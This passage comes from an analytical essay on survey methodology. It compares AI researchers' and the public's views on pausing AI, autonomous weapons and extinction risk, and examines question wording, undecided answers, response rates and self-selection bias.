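The closest thing to a direct comparison is a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. Respondents rated the statement that developers should never choose to build such systems on a scale from −2 to 2. The mean rating was 0.20 among the public and −0.70 among researchers.

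Among the public, 41 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed, compared with 17 percent and 59 percent of researchers. Each respondent saw seven of 14 statements, chosen at random, so about half of each group answered this one. At that sample size, the 24-point gap in agreement has a margin of error of about 6 points.

The result is only indirect evidence about support for a general pause. A person could want companies never to build AI that feels pain but to develop all other AI as quickly as possible. The word "never" also makes the statement a poor test of support for a pause, because someone who wants to wait 20 years before building such systems should disagree with it.

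The two groups may also have differed in what they thought they would give up by never building AI with subjective experience. Most of the public thought AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A smaller share of researchers thought so, and never a majority for any task in the survey. Many members of the public would therefore expect to lose some useful machines under the restriction, while researchers could expect to build the same machines without experience. This should have made the restriction easier for researchers to accept, but they were the group that rejected it.

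Both groups were more reluctant to involve the government. Sixty-six percent of researchers disagreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience. Among the public, 31 percent supported a ban and 41 percent opposed it. Public support for a ban was 10 points lower than for the statement that developers should never build such systems, which is a reason not to assume that people who oppose superintelligence also want it banned.

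Sixty-six percent of the public agreed with immediate regulation, a milder measure, compared with 41 percent of researchers. The public therefore favoured more restriction than researchers did, whether the question was about a developer's choice, a ban or ordinary rules. That difference is unlikely to disappear entirely for AI in general, but these answers don't measure how large it would be.

### What the employees' letter can measure

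On 28 July 2026, employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

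The letter asks for the means to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the request, also stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it isn't a call to change the pace now. An employee who considers the present speed ideal could sign it as a precaution. Much of the coverage described a stronger demand, as in the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

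Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) goes further and describes a "chilling consensus" among the people building AI. A list of signatures can't establish a consensus, because it doesn't show how many people could have signed. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Simon Willison. That would be 13 percent of those in a position to sign if there were 10,000 of them, but less than 3 percent if there were 50,000.

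Even with the right denominator, the share who signed would give only a minimum estimate of support. Some people who didn't sign opposed the request, but others never saw the letter, wanted something stronger or worried about their careers. The last group may be sizeable. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories had chosen to remain anonymous. People at companies whose leaders had signed could also have felt pressure to sign. The count rose by 17 percent in the first few days, but all of that growth could have come from people who already held the same view and had only just heard of the letter.

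The letter shows that well over a thousand people inside these companies, some of them in charge of frontier research, want governments to prepare for a possible slowdown. It is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think, because some signatories may not be researchers, and many researchers work at universities.

A survey of a random sample of staff would provide the missing share. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests a similar survey, which would ask employees of the leading laboratories whether they would publicly sign a pledge to stop work under certain conditions. An anonymous survey could also show how many are opposed and how many are undecided.

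### How far apart are the two groups?

The best available comparison on pace puts the researchers of 2023 beside the public of 2026.

| Group | Slower, or "too fast" | Current pace, or "about right" | Faster, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| US adults, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The same share of researchers and the public is satisfied with the pace of AI development. The share who want it slower is about 30 percentage points higher among the public, and the share who want it faster is about 30 points higher among researchers.

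Some differences in wording probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers could assume that a slowdown would affect every project equally, so they didn't have to worry about a rival country or company pulling ahead. AP-NORC's question about the pace in the United States did not include that assumption. Just Capital found that many Americans worry about losing ground to rivals, so even more of them might have favoured a slower pace if told that everyone would slow down together.

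The three years between the surveys are a bigger problem, because each group judged the speed of AI at the time, and AI sped up in between. A researcher who chose "current speed" in 2023 and still wants that same rate would now have to answer "slower". If everyone who chose "current speed" did that, 62 percent of researchers would favour slower progress, almost as many as the public. The gap could therefore have nearly closed even if no researcher changed their mind about the ideal pace. Others may have grown used to faster progress, or come to want more of it, and we can't tell from the 2023 answers how common either reaction is.

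The evidence that researchers and the public differ on restricting AI is stronger than the evidence for how far apart they are on its pace. Dreksler and colleagues asked both groups the same questions in the same month, and the public was clearly more willing to limit one kind of AI. The answers on pace point in the same direction, but they aren't enough on their own to show that researchers and the public are still 30 points apart.

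No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers and the public, in the same words, whether AI development in general should pause. A useful question would specify how long the pause would last, which systems it would cover and whether other countries would take part. Otherwise, a researcher might reject a pause, thinking of a worldwide halt to all AI work, while a member of the public might approve it, thinking of a six-month delay to the next chatbot.

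## Experiments and contrasts in question wording

Pollsters can measure the effect of such details with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents different wordings or information and compare the answers. Some polls instead ask the same people two versions of a question, which is a weaker test because respondents can see what has changed.

Almost all of these experiments tested only the public. They show how large a false gap could appear when researchers and the public answer differently worded questions, as they did in most of the comparisons on autonomous weapons and pauses. They can't show that a gap on a matched question, such as the 39-point gap in Pew's survey, would shrink under another wording, because new wording changes the gap only if it shifts one group's answers more than the other's.

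### Autonomous weapons

The political scientist Michael Horowitz published the best-known experiment on autonomous weapons in 2016. Some of the Americans in the sample read a question with no context, and 48 percent of them opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure (Carpenter 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*). Others first read that the weapons would protect US troops, or read how effective they were compared with other weapons. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary (Horowitz 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*).

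Horowitz later said in a lecture that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, as The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports. That is too strong. Carpenter points out that 50 percent of respondents still opposed the weapons after reading that they were both necessary and effective. (This is slightly more than the 48 percent who opposed them on the plain question. The extra support may have come from people who had been unsure, or the two questions may have had different answer options.)

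Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, objects that Horowitz tested only reasons to favour them. No version of the question mentioned civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz replies that most people with a view already opposed the weapons, so the useful test was whether favourable circumstances could weaken that opposition. Horowitz also argues that a plain question isn't neutral, since someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones too. Both have a point, but the plain question is better for comparing the public with researchers, unless the researchers also read about rivals or the safety of troops.

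Two polls measure the size of the rivals effect. Brookings, a US think tank, surveyed 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The Gallup results are from Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. The table shows percentages. For 2025, "unsure" is the percentage left after subtracting supporters and opponents.

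| Should the US develop the weapons? | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, AI for warfare | 30 | 39 | 32 |
| 2018, if adversaries are already developing it | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 2025, autonomous AI weapons | 39 | 48 | 13 |
| 2025, if other nations develop them first | 53 | 32 | 15 |

In both polls, taken seven years apart, support rose by about 15 points. The share of unsure people hardly changed, so the net gain in support came from opponents.

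In the earlier surveys, the share of researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons was 22 points higher than the share of Americans who opposed the weapons. Mentioning other nations lowered opposition in Gallup's poll by 16 points. If a pollster had mentioned other nations to the public but not to researchers, and the effect had been the same size, the gap would have grown to 38 points without any change in either group's beliefs.

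In both polls the same people appear to have answered both versions. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 people in the United States, included a proper experiment, which confirmed that support rises when people learn that rivals are already developing such weapons. Support also rises when they learn that allies are. The paper presents its results as evidence that security concerns can override opposition, but an ally's weapons programme poses little threat. Some people may find a weapon more acceptable once friendly countries are building it.

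Competition from other countries didn't change support for international cooperation to limit the weapons. This fits a result from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, which had people read arguments on both sides before giving an opinion. Majorities found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that it could give enemies an advantage, but 74 percent still wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons. People can consistently want their country to match a rival's weapons and also want a treaty that bans those weapons in both countries.

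Information about the risk of error produced a much larger shift. *Algorithmic Aversion?* surveyed 999 US adults in June 2022. They read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria and chose whether a commander should attack a suspected training camp with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. With no information about errors, 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups were told how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents.

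The study gives the effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the other one, so 7 percent is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Telling people that both drones carried the same risk multiplied the odds by 2.0. A modestly lower risk for the autonomous drone multiplied them by a further 10.2. Starting from the 7 percent, this gives

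$$0.075 \times 2.01 \times 10.24 \approx 1.55, \qquad \frac{1.55}{1 + 1.55} \approx 0.61$$

so about 61 percent would have preferred the autonomous drone, compared with about 13 percent when the risks were equal. A much lower risk added little more, and that last increase could be chance.

The jump from 13 to 61 percent is more than twice the 22-point gap between researchers and Americans, though the forced choice contributes to it. A person who would accept either drone still had to pick one, so a small advantage could determine the answer. For the same reason, we can't assume that everyone in the 93 percent who chose the remote-controlled drone in the first group opposes autonomous weapons.

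A separate sample of 300 people estimated the risk of misidentifying targets in the same scenario, on average, at around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. People who read the version with no error rates therefore probably assumed their own, which supports Horowitz's argument that a plain question isn't neutral. Researchers and the public could also answer differently despite sharing the same moral views, because they may assume different error rates. But people who thought the drones equally risky still tended to prefer the one with a human pilot, so errors don't fully explain the objection.

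Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which information about risk had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

Some opponents are probably harder to persuade than others. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether they care about what the weapon is or what it does. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but not generally less supportive across all six military uses. A question about "military AI" could therefore miss their objection. If a larger share of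 researchers than of the public objects on principle, mentioning rivals would move researchers less, and the gap between the two groups would widen. A version of Horowitz's experiment with AI researchers could test this.

Support depends on the action the question describes as well as the circumstances. In a 2026 poll published by ITIF, 21 percent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 71 percent agreed that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend itself, even without deploying them. These results are consistent because 49 percent wanted research without deployment and another 21 percent wanted both, which adds up to 70 percent, close to the 71 percent who agreed with research and development.

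### The arms race with China

The rivals and risk experiments changed the situation people were judging, so a different answer didn't mean anyone was inconsistent. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey instead kept the situation the same and varied the arguments.

Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group then went straight to the questions. The other three first read a short news article:

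- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

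On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement on investment and the one on cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. A poll that included only one of the statements could have made the same public look hawkish or conciliatory, depending on which statement it used.

The articles had little effect. Only the one quoting Musk clearly changed preferences, by lowering agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the drop at 27 percent in one place and call it slight in another. A 27 percent fall in the share of people who agree wouldn't be slight, so they may mean 0.27 points on the agreement scale.

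Even that effect is hard to interpret. The Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war but had no clear effect, so the Musk result could be partly due to the speaker, the details of the text or chance. In addition, the group that read no article had already learned about an arms race, so the articles had less to add.

The public rated managing US-China competition as much more important than researchers did, but the two groups saw different wording. The public's version was "Prevent escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race", with a description that mentioned catastrophic accidents, while the researchers' version was about reducing risks from competition. If warnings change Americans' views as little as these articles did, the description probably explains only a small part of the gap.

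The wording also differed on autonomous weapons, where the two groups had seemed to agree. The public rated how important it was to ban the use of these weapons, while researchers rated treaties against their misuse. Even someone who supports the weapons could favour such treaties.

Some changes in wording make no detectable difference. In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether people read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. Overall, 82 percent agreed, and the differences between the versions were small enough to be due to chance. They also asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate within 10, 20 or 50 years, and the choice of time frame made no significant difference.

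### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of question format on record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave their estimate by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is larger by a factor of

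$$0.05 \times 15{,}000{,}000 = 750{,}000$$

The institute changed both the examples and the answer format, so it's unclear from the result which mattered more. Either could have had a large effect. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 percent, while "1 in X" lets people give any smaller probability, and the lightning example gets people thinking in six-figure numbers.

When both groups answered in percentages, the graduates gave slightly lower probabilities than the institute's specialists. The graduates' median was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI, compared with 6 percent and 3 percent for the specialists. College graduates aren't the general public, but this is some evidence against the idea that people outside the field always give higher probabilities of extinction. If a pollster had compared the specialists' 6 percent with the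 graduates' answers in odds, the specialists' estimate would have appeared 900,000 times as high.

Nobody knows how far researchers' answers would fall if they gave odds instead of percentages. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect specialists less than the public because most specialists had already formed views. If so, the gap between the two groups would depend on the format even when both answered the same question. Specialists could appear far more worried than the graduates when both gave odds, even if their percentages were almost the same.

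Critics of the Expert Survey have used this experiment to argue that researchers who answer "5 percent" may really mean something much smaller. AI Impacts gives four replies:

- A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001 percent and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many researchers gave 10 percent, 50 percent or more. If 5 percent stands for a minuscule chance, it is hard to say what those answers stand for.
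- The effect has appeared only once, as far as AI Impacts knows, and it is unclear which format brings out people's beliefs more accurately.
- If further thought led people to tiny probabilities, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI should give lower answers. They gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

The first two replies deal well with rounding. At most half of the researchers answered below 5 percent on the open-ended version. Even if all of them had entered 1 percent and meant zero, the median would not change and the mean would fall only from 16.2 to 15.7 percent.

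AI Impacts' replies deal less well with the possibility that many researchers have no number in mind and make one up to suit the scale. Such a researcher might answer "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", and "1 in 100,000" to mean the same thing when asked for odds. The fourth reply is the best evidence against this, though people who already feared advanced AI may have been more likely to think about it. A survey could test this directly by asking a random half of researchers for odds and the rest for percentages.

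### Open and closed questions

The Expert Survey asked researchers for the probability of extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let researchers answer in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Existential risk appeared in only 3.4 percent of answers, and alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, appeared in 4.0 percent. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1).

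The figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided the categories. It counted advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent), general fears that AI is unsafe (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately. Combining these with existential risk and with alignment and control gives at most 12.0 percent, still a small minority, since some answers may have fallen into more than one of the five categories.

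The 3.4 percent is the share of answers that named extinction, while the Expert Survey's median of 5 percent is an estimate of its probability, so the two figures are compatible. Suppose 100 researchers all see a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance that AI will flood the internet with false news. If they all name false news as their main worry, nobody names extinction, but the median probability is still 5 percent. In another group of 100, three people might put the chance of extinction at 80 percent and the others at zero. If only those three name extinction, it makes up 3 percent of the answers, but the median probability is zero.

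A reasonable objection is that extinction would be so much worse than false news that anyone who really sees a 5 percent chance of it should worry about it most. If worry were probability multiplied by harm, most of the researchers in the Expert Survey would have to name extinction as their main worry, and the low figure in the London survey would cast doubt on their 5 percent estimate.

But most people tend to worry about what is close, familiar or within their power to change, and they answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. Still, the contrast suggests that many researchers who assign extinction a probability of 5 percent don't treat it as their main concern about AI. Doubts about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive can't fully explain this, because even among researchers who thought it was inevitable, only 5 percent named existential risk or alignment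 as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it wasn't.

O'Donovan's respondents also answered a closed question, and comparing their answers to the two questions shows how much a list can change the results within one sample. When they could tick any number of harms, use of data without consent was among the top three. When they described their main worry in their own words, only 4.0 percent named privacy and 1.1 percent named training data. Researchers can think misuse of data is a real harm without it being their main worry.

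The drone experiment showed a similar contrast among the public. When people explained their choice in their own words, they rarely mentioned who would be responsible for civilian deaths. In a separate survey of 1,037 people that asked about accountability directly, 57 percent said it would be harder to establish legally for an autonomous drone. A pollster who gave the public a list of answers but asked researchers an open-ended question could easily conclude that the public cares more about accountability, even if the two groups felt the same.

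### "Don't know" answers

Researchers answer "don't know" much less often than the public does, so the gap between the two groups can depend on how a pollster treats those answers. For example, 47 percent of university researchers favored requiring explicit permission for training data, 10 points more than the UK public (37 percent), but 5 percent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent of the public.

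If *s* is the share who want permission and *d* is the share who don't know, the share among people with an opinion is

$$\frac{s}{1-d}$$

Excluding 5 percent of researchers and 25 percent of the public from the denominators raises the share who wanted permission from 47 to 49.5 percent among university researchers and from 37 to 49.3 percent among the public, so the 10-point gap almost disappears. The 5 percent comes from the whole researcher sample, so the figure for university researchers is approximate. Industry researchers, 43 percent of whom wanted permission before the exclusion, go from 6 points above the public to 4 points below it.

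Dropping the "don't know" answers means assuming that the people who gave them would have split the same way as everyone else, which may not be true. The table shows the gap between university researchers and the public under other assumptions, in percentages and percentage points.

| How the undecided would answer | Researchers | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like everyone else in their group | 49.5 | 49.3 | 0 |
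| All want permission | 52 | 62 | −10 |
| None want permission | 47 | 37 | 10 |
| Only undecided researchers want it | 52 | 37 | 15 |
| Only undecided members of the public want it | 47 | 62 | −15 |

The last two rows are unlikely extremes, but they show that these answers alone can't establish which group favors permission more. How to treat undecided respondents depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how many people already support such a rule should use the 37 percent, because an undecided person isn't a supporter. Someone who wants to know whether researchers and the public lean in different directions should compare only those with an opinion and report how many people that leaves out.

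"Don't know" answers can also make two groups appear to differ when they hold the same views. Suppose that in each group, 60 percent of people with an opinion support a policy and 40 percent oppose it. If 5 percent of researchers and 25 percent of the public answer "don't know", the published figures will show 57 percent of researchers and 45 percent of the public in support, and 38 percent of researchers and 30 percent of the public opposed. A report that gave only the support figures would make researchers seem 12 points more in favour.

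Changes in question wording can also make trends hard to interpret. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans by telephone whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Zhang and Dafoe asked an updated version online in 2018, with "AI" in place of "computers". Agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003, but the share who disagreed was about the same as in the past, and the share who said they didn't know had risen by 18 points. People may have become less certain about jobs rather than more pessimistic, or they may have found "AI" harder to judge than "computers". Moving the survey online may also have increased "don't know" answers, although studies disagree about whether online surveys have this effect.

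## Who ends up in the samples

Even a perfectly worded survey can mislead if the people who answer it differ from the group they are supposed to represent. This can happen because the pollster's list leaves some people out or because some people on it don't reply. Both problems are harder to correct in surveys of AI researchers than in surveys of the public, because nobody knows the makeup of the full population of researchers.

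### Whom the lists leave out

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey team draws its sample. In surveys of researchers, the frame also determines who counts as a researcher.

| Survey | Sampling frame | People emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 3,030 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal in 2022 | 20,066 |
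| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Random sample of authors of arXiv papers on AI since 2020 | 99,516 |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 conferences | 7,933 |

The choice of machine learning conferences seems to matter little. When the Expert Survey expanded from two venues to six, authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as authors from the other four. But all six venues publish mainly technical work. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey leaves out FAccT and AIES. These are two leading conferences on AI ethics, and Pew's list included both.

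The arXiv list is the broadest. O'Donovan and colleagues chose it partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use the site. It could include anyone who had co-authored one paper in the site's AI categories in the previous four years. Even so, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was only in English, which probably put off some researchers in non-English-speaking countries.

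All four lists miss employees of AI companies who neither publish nor speak at conferences, including engineers who train leading models and may know more about them than most conference authors do. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers may become harder to reach as secretive companies come to dominate the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, acknowledges that it included too few industry researchers relative to their influence.

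Company researchers who do publish are also less likely to respond. Grace's team looked up the jobs of 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 randomly chosen nonrespondents. People in industry were only 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents.

Including more of these published company researchers would probably change the results only slightly. In Pew's sample, 66 percent of experts worked at universities and 21 percent at private companies. Among the company experts, 63 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55 percent of those at universities. A sample split evenly between the two groups would have given 59 percent, 3 points more than the published figure. In the Expert Survey, the median probability given for extinction or a similar outcome was 5 percent in both academia and industry.

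There is no such evidence for staff who don't publish. They might be more optimistic because they believe in their employer's product, or more worried because they have seen models that the public hasn't.

### 4 percent, 7.6 percent and 15 percent

In an October 2025 defence of the Expert Survey, AI Impacts contrasts that survey's 15 percent response rate with 4 percent for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, whose own paper reports 7.6 percent. Both figures for the O'Donovan survey are arithmetically correct, but they are based on counts of different people.

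O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people. Of these, 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey and 5,318 finished it. After removing people who hadn't ticked "yes" on the consent form, the team analysed 4,260 of those who finished, or 4.3 percent of everyone invited.

The Expert Survey's 15 percent response rate is more comparable to the higher figure because it counts all 2,778 people who answered at least one question, whether or not they finished. It also excludes 1,607 email addresses that failed, which reduces the number invited from 20,066 to 18,459. O'Donovan and colleagues did not make this deduction.

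The table compares the two surveys using every address emailed.

| Who counts | O'Donovan and colleagues | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| Answered at least one question | Not published | 13.8% |
| Finished | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Included in the analysis | 4.3% | 13.8% |

The Expert Survey's response rate was two to three times as high on every measure, though comparing 15% with 4% suggests nearly four times. Payment probably explains some of the difference. Grace's team offered $50 after a pilot in which paid invitations got a substantially higher response rate, while O'Donovan and colleagues offered nothing.

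Pew defined the response rate for its expert survey more strictly. It counted only completed surveys and treated 444 people whose email addresses it couldn't find as nonrespondents, which gave a rate of 12 percent. Without those people, the rate would be 13 percent. Field got a 10 percent response rate from 1,090 invitations.

AI Impacts argues that a 15 percent response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this kind, citing an analysis that puts the expected rate at about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the rate was unusually low, but it doesn't show that the results are accurate, because most of the people invited still didn't respond.

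If *r* is the response rate, the share of everyone on the list who hold some opinion is

$$r \times \text{share among respondents} + (1-r) \times \text{share among nonrespondents}$$

In the Expert Survey, 57.8 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. For that share to fall to half of everyone with a working address, the share among nonrespondents would have to be

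$$\frac{50 - 0.15 \times 57.8}{0.85} \approx 49$$

percent. So if nonrespondents were just 9 points less likely to give such an answer, the median for the whole list would be on the verge of dropping below 5 percent. It might drop only to 3 or 4 percent, which would still be a serious level of concern. But the response rate alone can't rule out a difference of that size.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

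Critics suspect that researchers who answer these surveys differ from those who don't. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the survey questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task.

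Critics of a survey don't necessarily add to its nonresponse bias. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part, so his answers are in the results, but he later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Mitchell didn't take part because she rarely answers requests for work from strangers. Refusals like hers bias the results only if people who ignore such emails hold different views about AI from those who reply.

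In replies published by AI Impacts, Grace addresses different stages at which unconcerned researchers might drop out. One reply is that the invitation didn't mention risk, so most recipients couldn't have decided whether to take part based on the extinction questions. Some could have guessed that the survey would cover risk, since the email named members of the team and linked to earlier surveys, but Grace doubts that many did.

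Another reply is that 95 percent of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey finished it. Even if the people who left were the least worried, the median for everyone who began would be the answer now at about the 47th percentile, which is the same as the reported median of 5 percent. People leaving partway through therefore can't have had a large effect. This argument doesn't work for the 2022 survey, which only 73 percent finished. If those who left had been the least worried, the true median would have been less than a third of the way up the finishers' answers, ranked from least to most worried.

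The 95 percent also leaves out people who looked at the questions and answered none, as Dietterich may have done. In 2023 there were 492 of them, or 15 percent of those who opened the survey. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, the median among everyone who opened the survey would fall just below 5 percent. That extreme case is unlikely, because they could see at most three pages and only the third mentioned extinction.

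Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5 percent, compared with 9 percent among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". Committed campaigners are unlikely to be in the first group, so they probably don't explain its 5 percent.

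Respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the subject were also too few to produce the overall result, since they made up only 10.3 percent of the total. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, 53 percent of the other respondents would have done so too.

(Grace and colleagues also report that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. That can't be right if the group's median for the same question was 5 percent, as another table in their paper says.)

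### What the checks can't exclude

All these checks compare respondents with each other, so they can't show how respondents differ from people who didn't take part. Of two researchers who have given AI risk very little thought, the one who spends 16 minutes on a survey about the future of AI could still be more worried than the one who deletes the email. The checks also can't correct for the absence of committed sceptics. A researcher who has thought hard about extinction from AI and dismissed it belongs in the group that has thought "a lot" about it. If such researchers refuse to take part, that group will look more worried than it is.

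AI Impacts has a little evidence on how common such refusals are. In 2024 it gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why. Only 12 replied, and two said they wanted to prevent effects they expected from this sort of research, such as a shift in attention from systemic problems to long-term risks. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10 percent of nonrespondents have such motives, and expects little effect on the results even if that many do.

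The calculation above supports that, provided the nonrespondents who didn't refuse on principle resemble the respondents. Suppose 10 percent of nonrespondents refused on principle and would all have given answers below 5 percent, while the others would have answered like the respondents. Then 52 percent of nonrespondents would have given at least 5 percent, which is above the 49 percent at which the median starts to drop. But many of the others may have ignored the email without reading any questions, and some would have refused too if they had read them.

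Comparing respondents with nonrespondents is somewhat reassuring, though the comparison covers only facts the team could find online. Researchers in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Those who had studied there gave a median probability of 10 percent for extinction or a similar outcome, so a more balanced sample would have shown slightly more worry.

Mitchell guessed correctly that junior people would be more likely to answer. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average researcher. But of those who did, 59 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, about the same as respondents overall. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

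Campaigners therefore probably didn't create the 5 percent median, though it might not have been exactly 5 percent if everyone had answered. The mean of 16.2 percent is less reliable, because extra participation by the most worried researchers could raise it without moving the median. Grace suggests a better test in which some researchers are paid much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents answer differently.

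O'Donovan and colleagues also expect some self-selection in their sample, but they report no comparison with nonrespondents, so it is unclear whether people worried about extinction were more or less likely to answer the survey.

### An audience that chose the topic

Self-selection can be strong when people know the subject in advance, as a public event at Harvard in March 2026 shows. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the physicist Greg Kestin, reports the results for the 89 who answered questions before and after the talk.

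The audience's median estimate of the extinction risk was about 50 percent even before the talk. The researchers' 5 percent came from a different question, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to selection. Ninety-three percent of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On the same question, worded identically, 70 percent of US voters agreed in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

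These surveys were up to three years apart, and only four of the 89 people were undergraduates. Still, it would have been badly wrong to treat the audience as typical of people around Harvard. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate of the risk was 50.5 percent, which already differed from the researchers' mean by 34 points. Hearing the case for alarm raised it by only 6.4 points, to 56.9 percent.

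The Expert Survey can't have had a selection problem this large if its invitation worked as intended. Researchers received an email about AI progress and an offer of $50, whereas people chose to attend an event with a catastrophe in its title.

Interest in AI can also draw optimists into a sample. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel in which humans and AI work together. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't, with mean scores of 3.63 and 3.13. After a test mailing to experts produced very few completed surveys, Pew Research Center rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more. If the new wording appealed most to enthusiasts, it widened the gap between the experts and the public.

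### Random samples and volunteers

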